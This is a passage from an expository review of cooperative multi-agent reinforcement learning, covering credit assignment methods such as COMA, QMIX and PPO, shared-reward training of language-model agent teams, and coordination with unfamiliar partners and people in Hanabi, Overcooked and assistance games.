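Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used this arrangement to assign credit. Their method, COMA, trains a policy network for the agents and a single central network called the critic. The critic learns Q(s, a), the total future reward the team can expect after joint action a in state s. To judge one agent's action, the program holds the teammates' actions fixed and asks the critic what the team could have expected from each action the agent might have taken. It averages these values, weighted by the agent's current probabilities, and subtracts the average from the value of what the agent actually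 did:

advantage of agent i = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with agent i's action changed to b),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions b and πᵢ(b) is its probability of choosing b. The agent then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

In the example above, a perfect critic would remove all the noise. The teammates' points appear in both terms of the advantage and cancel, leaving s₁. The gradient estimate is then s₁² = 1/4 in every episode.

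Difference rewards, an older approach, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action. This requires a sensible default and an extra simulation for each agent, and COMA needs neither. COMA's critic also stays a manageable size because it takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs five outputs instead of one for each of the nearly ten million joint actions.

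Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient on average. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, any baseline will do if it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. For such a baseline b, the average contribution is

Σ π(u) ∇ln π(u) b = b ∇Σ π(u) = b ∇1 = 0,

with the sums running over the agent's actions u.

COMA makes the steps less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, and it can't prevent a team from settling on a poor equilibrium. Suppose an agent in the two-option game chooses A with probability 0.6 and its partner has just chosen B. The baseline is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so A's advantage is −0.4 and B's is +0.6. If the partner usually chooses B, COMA trains the agent to choose B too. Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

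Teams trained with COMA fought small StarCraft battles against the game's scripted AI. With three marines on each side, they won 87% of battles on average, compared with 47% and 56% for two versions in which each agent had its own critic. Two versions with a central critic but no counterfactual baseline each won 83%, so most of the gain there came from centralising the critic. The baseline mattered more with five marines, where COMA won 81% and the two central-critic versions without it won 67% and 71%. With two dragoons and three zealots, COMA beat the other learners but won only 47% of battles, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

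### Adding up the agents' values

Value decomposition is another way to use central training. Each agent's network gives a score to each of that agent's actions. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), training adjusts all the networks together so that the sum of the chosen actions' scores predicts the team's future reward. The sum is highest when every agent picks its own highest-scoring action, so the agents can find the joint action with the highest total without searching through all the combinations.

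A sum can't describe most payoff tables, however. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the cost with a game of two steps. The first agent chooses which of two tables the pair will play next. In one table, every outcome pays 7. The other is:

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
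| First agent chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| First agent chooses B | 1 | 8 |

If all four outcomes are equally common in the training data, the best-fitting sum assigns them −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. BB correctly ranks first, but its estimated value is 6.5 instead of 8. The first agent therefore prefers the table where the reward is always 7. The trained VDN networks made this mistake, estimating 6.51 for the outcome worth 8.

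### Monotone mixing

Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with another neural network that mixes the agents' scores into a team value. This network can combine the scores in many ways, but the team value must never fall when one agent's score rises. QMIX ensures this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the game, which is available during training. Each agent can still pick its own highest-scoring action, and together these actions have the highest team value. In the two-step game, QMIX estimated the best outcome at 8.00 and earned 8.

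QMIX could not represent the table above if the 0 were a 2. It cannot represent the two-option game either. If the first agent scores A at least as high as B, the restriction requires A to have at least as high a team value as B whatever the partner does. But in this game, the better option is whichever one the partner chooses.

QMIX can still find the best outcome in such games, depending on the data. The next table shows the monotone values that fit the two-option game with the smallest average squared error.

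| Outcome | True payoff | Best fit if all outcomes are equally common | Best fit if each agent chooses A one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

With evenly spread data, both agents learn to prefer A. If they have mostly been playing B, the best fit makes both prefer B, and acting on that preference produces more data from B. The agents can then get stuck on B, as players who follow their own payoff gradients can, even though this method has full access to the joint actions during training.

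Monotone mixing also can't represent the payoff table for the two robots that must use different doors. Robohub's *Why do Policy Gradient Methods work so well in Cooperative MARL?* (2022) proves this for every value decomposition that keeps the agents' individual choices consistent with the best joint action, and concludes that such methods cannot represent an optimal policy. That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, because a monotone mix can give its highest value to one of the two arrangements that work. The robots would then act correctly, even though the mix gets other payoffs wrong. Training may not find such a mix, because with evenly spread data, another monotone fit has the same squared error but gives as high a value to sending both robots to one of the doors as to sending them to different doors.

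### PPO with only the team reward

Researchers have compared these methods mostly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues describe in the same paper. Each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. A full match of StarCraft is zero-sum, but SMAC is a common-interest game because a fixed script controls the enemy and the agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory.

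Rashid and colleagues tested the methods on 14 battles, and QMIX had the highest overall win rate. COMA did much worse than QMIX and VDN, and worse even than independent Q-learning, which makes no attempt at credit assignment. They attribute COMA's poor results to less efficient use of data, since it has to train on new episodes while the Q-learning methods can reuse old ones.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then tried a simpler method, an independent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method that uses clipping to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. In the independent version, each agent estimates future rewards from its own observations and treats the team reward as its own. The agents share one network. This method beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps.

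Without clipping, the agents performed poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents disastrous updates and so makes the changing environment less of a problem.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran a larger comparison and gave QMIX an equally large search for good settings. Independent PPO did at least as well as QMIX on 21 of 23 maps. They also tested PPO with a central value function, which uses extra information during training to predict the team's reward but does not single out any agent's contribution. The median win rates on some of the harder maps were:

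| Battle | Independent PPO | PPO with central value function | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5% | 89.1% | 75.8% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 98.4% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

PPO also did well in football drills against scripted opponents, where it scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, compared with 3% to 16% for QMIX.

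Sharing a network may be one reason why the team reward was enough. In the earlier example, each episode gives a shared network n gradient estimates, one from each agent, which sum to (s₁ + … + sₙ)². The noise in this sum is √(2(n − 1)/n) times the signal. For ten agents the ratio is 1.34, compared with 3 when they learn separately, and it stays below 1.42 however large the team. The benefit is greatest when all the agents need to learn the same behaviour, as in this example, and smaller when they have to specialise.

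Small differences in implementation can also affect results more than the choice of method. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cited a 0% win rate for PPO with a central value function in the battle against 24 zerglings, while Yu and colleagues got 100% from a method of the same name.

### What the StarCraft results leave open

The PPO results weaken one argument that common-interest games are harder to learn in. If credit assignment were the main obstacle, methods with no mechanism for it should have fallen far behind, and on most of these maps they didn't. But SMAC may not contain the other obstacles.

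One of these is the penalty for miscoordination that drives agents away from the best action in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found no sign of it in SMAC. They suggest this is because a battle unfolds over many steps, so agents can turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. On a separate hunting task with such a penalty, independent PPO was driven away from the best action, as many value-decomposition methods are.

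SMAC also tests partial information less than it appears to. *SMACv2* (2022) describes an experiment in which agents could observe only their own ID number and the current time step, so they could learn only a fixed schedule of actions. They did much worse overall than agents with normal observations but still performed well on a range of maps, where the battles were so predictable that a memorised routine was often good enough. *SMACv2* concludes that the field needs a benchmark with more randomness.

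The card game Hanabi is a better test of private information, because players have to infer what is in their own hands from their partners' hints. Yu and colleagues report these average scores, out of a maximum of 25:

| Players | Independent PPO | PPO with central value function | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 21.28 |

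Independent PPO scores slightly higher than PPO with a central value function when there are two players, but falls further behind with each added player. It also trailed by the most in the largest StarCraft battle, which had 27 agents. Both patterns fit the idea that independent learning gets harder as teams grow. They don't isolate credit assignment as the cause, because the central value function helps by using hidden information, and every agent still gets the same reward.

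These benchmarks show that the team reward alone can train teams of several agents to a high standard when miscoordination lowers the reward only slightly. They don't show whether common-interest games are harder to learn in than zero-sum games, because none of these studies trained the same networks on a comparable zero-sum task.

### Language models with a shared outcome

Researchers have begun to train teams of language models in the same way. They often start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and the results are compared. In a multi-agent version, a whole team makes each attempt. If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that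 any agent wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including any bad advice that a teammate ignored.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works, up to May 2026, on training teams of LLM agents and related topics. Ten used a purely shared reward. Only one explicitly estimated what would have happened without a particular message.

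Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, argue that a shared reward encourages free-riding. They study pairs of models in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward for the Solver's solo answer. This credit is zero if the Solver is right both times, and negative if the Solver is right alone but wrong after reading the reasoning. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a combination of the joint and solo results.

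Li and colleagues trained the pairs on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others, called MATH500. Under GRPO, the accuracies were:

| Base model | Before training | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

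CCPO scored higher in all four cases, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points. With 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two points. Including the other test sets, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different optimizer, GSPO, it won seven, lost five and tied three. Some differences were large in both directions. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, CCPO was 15 points ahead with one model and 12.5 behind with another. CCPO also used more computation because it had to generate and check extra answers.

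Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo reward, as CCPO does, can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, so the proof doesn't show that CCPO is less noisy than the shared reward in their experiments.

### Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who communicate through a message board and share files. All the agents are copies of one 120-billion-parameter model and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. The training program adds up the whole organisation's rewards and gives every token from every agent the same advantage, without estimating what any agent contributed. It also penalises faulty tool calls and hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows.

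Training covered 147 environments, including software, finance and research tasks, and some attempts lasted more than five hours. Each attempt had a time limit, so organisations that worked in parallel could earn more reward in that time. Each update used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first, and later as many as 900 groups, because the training signal was noisy.

Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers the model working alone and in organisations of different sizes. After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. It scored 39.0% on a set of advanced olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% for the single agent. It did worse on the Terminal-Bench programming tasks, scoring 41.6% against the single agent's 48.3%.

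Much of this advantage came from doing more work. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much as the whole organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had been ahead. Eight agents working independently, with a ninth run to pick the best answer, scored within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's clearer benefit was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time.

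Nemotron 3 Super, a model built on the same base but without this training, did worse in the organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This suggests the training taught the agents something about working together, although Zarov and colleagues caution that Nemotron may instead have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

### Is individual credit worth the trouble?

The two papers' results conflict less than their methods suggest. Avalon-M1 is evidence that a team can improve without individual credit, and CCPO is some evidence that a team can improve slightly more with it. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly, but only for two agents answering mathematics questions, and without using the same amount of computation for each. Zarov and colleagues trained teams of up to nine on much longer tasks but didn't run a version with individual credit, so we can't tell from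 their result whether it would have produced a better team, or the same team with far fewer attempts.

Free-riding remains a reasonable worry, since a shared reward reinforces a useless contribution whenever the team succeeds. Over many attempts, useless contributions should be about as common in failures as in successes, so their effects average out, but this requires a larger batch. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks, many agents and many environments add noise, and they doubt that their method alone will scale to hundreds of agents.

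According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided the problem by training only the agent that hands out the work and freezing its helpers, because they found it hard to tell which agent deserved credit and found joint training unstable.

### What a benchmark score can show

All these scores come from teams whose members trained together, so they give little indication of how an agent would do with an unfamiliar partner. They also seldom show how far a team is from its best joint plan, because working out that plan is usually infeasible when agents have separate observations. In the two-step game, a team that earns 7 could clearly have earned 8. In a StarCraft battle, a win rate of 100% leaves no room for improvement, but a win rate of 70% could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

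In the battle with two dragoons and three zealots, COMA's best team won 65% of the time, while an earlier central controller had won 90%. That controller could see the whole map and use more powerful commands, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much better it learned.

*Coordination Matters* (2026) proposes evaluating how agents coordinate during a task as well as how they score, and compares independent learners, value decomposition and PPO this way. Such measures could help explain a poor result, but they wouldn't show how good a result was possible. QMIX won 9% of the time with six hydralisks against eight zealots, which might have suggested that the battle was nearly hopeless if independent PPO hadn't won 84% of the time with the same units.

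## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with people

An agent that plays well with its training partners may later have to work with another lab's agent or with a person. In a two-player zero-sum game, a new opponent is harmless in principle, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. In a common-interest game, an agent that was nearly perfect with its training partners can earn almost nothing with a new one.

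### When a mistake helps and when it hurts

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games in which an AI moves first and a person moves second. In the zero-sum game, the AI's best move leaves the person to choose between giving it 3 and giving it 7. The AI expects 3 and gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the common-interest game, the AI's best move leaves the person to choose between 8 for both and 1 for both. The AI expects 8, but if the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

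In general, a zero-sum equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent at least the value of the game, so an opponent's unexpected behaviour can't leave it with less than it expected. In a common-interest game, a team's best joint plan already earns the highest payoff available, so a partner who departs from it can't raise the payoff and may lower it.

This can happen even when the partner makes no mistake. Two robots that meet in a corridor will crash if one has learned to swerve to its left and the other to its right, although either habit works when both share it.

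### Overcooked with clones and people

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps and serve the soup. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens that pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in another, neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

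They first recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained neural networks to imitate the players, a method called behavioural cloning. They used half of the recordings to make a clone that agents could train with, and the other half to make a separate clone that stood in for a person during tests.

Agents trained in self-play or in a population of other agents scored very well with themselves and much worse with the test clone. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the clone was a weaker player. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test clone. The self-play agents scored far below this agent and had trouble matching even the first clone, which only imitated people. An agent trained with the first clone came closer to the score of the agent trained with the test clone.

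The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents trained with a clone scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, for example by stepping out of a route that the agent always took. The test clone couldn't adapt, so the simulations probably exaggerated how poorly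 self-play agents do with people.

Another possible explanation is that clones behave more randomly than trained agents, so training with one prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because population training should also have made agents more robust but didn't solve the problem. But they acknowledge that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

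### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how agents could prepare for a stranger without any data about them. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers. They earn a reward of 1 if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. They get nothing if they choose different levers.

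Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 in training. But these nine levers are interchangeable, so separate training runs usually settle on different ones. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both chose the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9 every time.

Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If both players choose the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise pick one of the nine at random, they earn

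0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

on average. This curve is highest at its ends, where it equals 0.11 for p = 0 and 0.9 for p = 1. In between, it dips below 0.10. The tenth lever would remain the better choice for strangers as long as it paid more than 1/9.

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected payoff when the two agents use the strategies π₁ and π₂, and let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. Self-play and other-play then have these objectives:

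Self-play: maximize J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play: maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

An agent trains with a partner whose labels the program shuffles in every episode. If both agents' strategy is "pull lever 3", random relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers, so the objective is 1/9. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so the objective for choosing it is 0.9.

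Other-play deals only with choices that are exactly equivalent. In the two-option game, swapping A and B changes the payoffs, because A yields 2 and B yields 1. Other-play is therefore identical to self-play there, and learners can still get stuck at B.

### Strangers in Hanabi

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Each successful play scores a point, up to 25, and the third wrong play ends the game.

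Agents can give these hints extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues describe a pair of agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to tell each other that the newest card was playable, a code no new partner could guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which introduced the game as a benchmark, teams of agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi by shuffling the five colours. They started from an existing method called SAD and trained twelve agents with each of four variants, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Some variants included an auxiliary task, in which the network also had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The average scores were:

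| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in the last column. Other-play helped, but the auxiliary task alone helped more, although its designers didn't intend it to solve this problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards. With other-play, the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while larger ones developed incompatible habits. One other-play agent learned the code "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Shuffling colours can't prevent such a code, because the rule is the same however the colours are labelled.

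Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best agent trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three wrong plays ended 45% of the games with the other-play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

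The self-play agent in this test had seemed fairly flexible because it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, far above the 2.52 in the table. That success didn't carry over to people. Doing well with separately trained agents may be necessary for working with people, as Hu and colleagues believe, but this result shows that it isn't sufficient.

### How much depends on training settings

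How well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners can depend heavily on one training setting, the size of the entropy bonus. This is the reward for randomizing that also makes the solution of a zero-sum game unique. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of policy-gradient training reaches the same joint policy wherever it starts, so agents from separate runs are fully compatible. In experiments on Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the size of the bonus had a very large effect on scores with separately trained partners, and the method set a new record for such scores in Hanabi.

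For example, adding each player's entropy, with a weight of 1, to the shared payoff in the two-option game gives an objective with a single peak, where both players choose A with probability of about 0.80. Learning reaches this peak from every starting point. If each player then switches to its most likely action, both play A and earn 2.

A large bonus can also make agents agree on a poor outcome. In the climbing game, the bonus keeps both agents close to random, so agents from separate runs would settle on the outcome worth 5 instead of the one worth 11. In the lever game, the safe lever has the lowest average payoff against a random partner, so agents would choose it least often.

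Because such settings matter, the usual test, which pairs agents from several runs of the same code, may be unreliable. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues wrote 22 versions of other-play for Yokai that differed in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 because the agents played badly even with their training partners. In the rest, agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, so the usual test was accurate here. But one team wrote all the versions, which is a milder test than having several laboratories write their own.

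### Ties that relabelling cannot break

The reasoning behind other-play also has a gap, which Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* using a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making the second.

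Without labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can use that result to match again, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan earns 0.5 on average, and both are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and their average is −0.5. Some runs of other-play learned to repeat, and others learned to switch.

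Treutlein and colleagues corrected the method by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each party trains several policies, scores them with the same fixed function and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that this is optimal for agents that share an algorithm but no labels. In their experiments, unfamiliar partners using the rule came close to the best possible score in the game.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider the repair unsatisfying. The scoring function can be arbitrary, so the parties have to agree on it beforehand, and they could just as well have agreed on a lever. Treutlein and colleagues propose that the parties be allowed to share only general ideas about how to learn, and no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague. People might agree that repeating a successful choice is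 more natural than switching, but no theorem about the game shows that repeating is better.

### Reading hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead controls how agents interpret each other's past actions. At level 1, an agent treats every past action as if it had been chosen at random. A random player is no more likely to hint "red" when the agent's newest card is playable, so the agent can't learn to read "red" as a message about that card. It learns only which of its cards are red.

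A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them. Since a level-1 agent chooses its hints for a purpose, the level-2 agent can infer more from them than their literal content. Each further level adds one more step of this reasoning. Each level has only one optimal policy given the beliefs set by the level below, so separate runs that train successfully should learn the same conventions.

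This method did best in a benchmark that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built for testing Hanabi agents with humanlike partners. They cloned players from more than 100,000 two-player games on the website hanab.live, then improved the clones with reinforcement learning while penalising departures from human play. The resulting partners, called human proxies, correctly predicted 63% of human moves in games they hadn't seen. Other researchers can test agents with the proxies online but can't download them, and they get 1,858 of the two-player games to train on. A team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. The scores with two players included:

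| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using human games. The large difference between other-play's mean and median suggests that its games usually went well but sometimes ended with a score of zero. In a smaller test, and without any training on Hanabi, the early-2025 language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 when its prompt described human conventions and 5.43 when it did not.

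More human data closed most of the remaining gap. An agent trained with a clone built from the full collection scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. This suggests that not knowing the local conventions is much of a stranger's disadvantage, although this agent also had the advantage of training on the data used to build its test partners.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

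Carroll and colleagues suggested that a single agent trained on many kitchens might learn more general habits, even in self-play. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. A habit such as walking to the third square from the left is useless when the next kitchen has a different layout, so agents have to learn something closer to the task itself.

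Jha and colleagues had 80 people play in two of the original kitchens, 40 in each. Their agents had not trained in these kitchens, while the main rival agents had. The new agents still scored higher with people than agents trained by fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with a population of self-play agents at various stages of training. They scored lower than agents trained by E3T, in which the training partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its actions. But people rated the new agents as the better partners and collided with them less often.

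This result weakens the case against self-play, since these agents trained only with themselves. Their advantage over agents trained in a single kitchen was largest in new kitchens, where agents trained with fictitious co-play and with E3T scored zero. Training in varied environments can't solve every coordination problem, however. An agent that had practised on thousands of lever games would still have no way to tell which of nine identical levers a stranger would pull.

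### Measuring conventions

A low score with a stranger suggests that the two players' conventions differ but doesn't show how. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) presents a way to measure how much Hanabi players convey beyond the literal content of their hints.

Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the chance that the play fails, given only the hints and the visible cards. In one example, eight unseen cards fit what the player knows about a card, and three of them are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fair, the player relies only on what it has seen, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A gap other than zero therefore means that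 the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond that literal content. This need not be an agreed code, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards also creates a gap.

Pairs of people had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, while simple rule-based agents playing with each other had a gap of −0.6. In recorded games with three older AI agents, people took similar risks with each, playing cards whose literal chance of failure averaged 38–41%, but how often these plays failed depended heavily on the agent. The failure rate was 14.4% with the most compatible agent and 34.4% with one that chose its hints without reasoning about intent.

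In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal, in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), compared people with five levels of off-belief agents. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Situation | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Card played right after a colour hint pointed to it | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Card played right after a colour hint pointed to a different card | not reported | 13.7 | 61.3 |

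Level-5 agents and people share one main convention, which is that a colour hint marks a card as playable. It accounts for about three-quarters of the level-5 agents' gap. People also use the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. In 193 such plays of cards that no hint had touched, the literal chance of failure averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Level-5 agents rarely attempt the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suspect that the method can't express such hints, because it builds up from a player who hints at random.

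A larger gap doesn't mean better play. The level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52. But an agent that relies on a convention can score much lower without it. When Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from playing any card they knew only by colour, the average score fell by 5.77 points. Blocking such plays only in the turn right after the hint lowered the score by 2.03 points, because the agents played many of the same cards a turn later. These agents had no chance to retrain, so the losses are upper limits.

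### Assistance games

The partner problem also affects a proposal for making AI systems serve people safely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching what the person does. Both gain when the robot understands θ, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

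Planning is easier here than in most common-interest games with private information. The robot has no private information, so the person can work out what the robot believes, and finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with a partial view. This avoids the jump in complexity that comes from two agents with separate observations. However, the solution includes a policy for the person, and engineers can set only the robot's policy.

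Suppose a person wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and puts out a red or blue cup before the robot makes the drink. The pair earns 1 if the drink is right and 0 otherwise. One perfect plan uses red for tea and blue for coffee, and another reverses the colours. If the robot learned the first plan and the person follows the second, the robot always makes the wrong drink, although it would be right half the time if it ignored the cups.

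How the robot interprets a cup depends on what it assumes about the person's habits. Suppose tea and coffee are equally likely at first. If the person puts out a red cup 90% of the time when wanting tea and 10% of the time when wanting coffee, a red cup makes tea 90% likely. If the person picks cups at random, the probability stays at 50%, and if the habits are reversed, it falls to 10%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, as a distinctive feature of assistance games, that the robot's new belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it observed. A robot with the right goal can therefore be confidently wrong about what the person wants if it assumes the wrong habits.

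When a robot assists several people, the game may no longer be one of common interest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximize the sum of several people's payoffs. If those people want different things, each may gain by misrepresenting their preferences, as voters sometimes do. The robot then has to allow for strategic behaviour as well as unfamiliar habits.

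### Small samples, two games and cloned partners

Most of the evidence on play with people comes from small studies of Overcooked and Hanabi. Hu and colleagues tested 20 people, Carroll and colleagues 60, and Jha and colleagues 80. The measurements of conventions cover many more plays, but most of the human games come from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may behave differently. The comparison with zero-sum games rests mainly on theory and on self-play programs' success against human experts. These studies didn't test the same agents against unfamiliar opponents in a matching zero-sum game.

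Testing agents with clones costs less than testing them with people, but the two kinds of test can rank agents differently. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) collects published Overcooked results. Fictitious co-play scored 157 with clones and 119 with people, while a method called PECAN scored 105 with clones and 134 with people. These figures come from papers with different set-ups, which may explain some of the reversal. The paper's own agent, which first picks a subtask such as fetching an onion and then works out the movements, scored 157 with clones and 165 with people.

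Dizdarević and colleagues call games with real people the ultimate test of their Hanabi proxies, but leave that test to future work. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the distinctively human ones. If the benchmark's proxies have the same weakness, an agent could score well with them without learning the finesse, and then fail to understand an experienced human player who uses it.

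## Language-model agents working in groups

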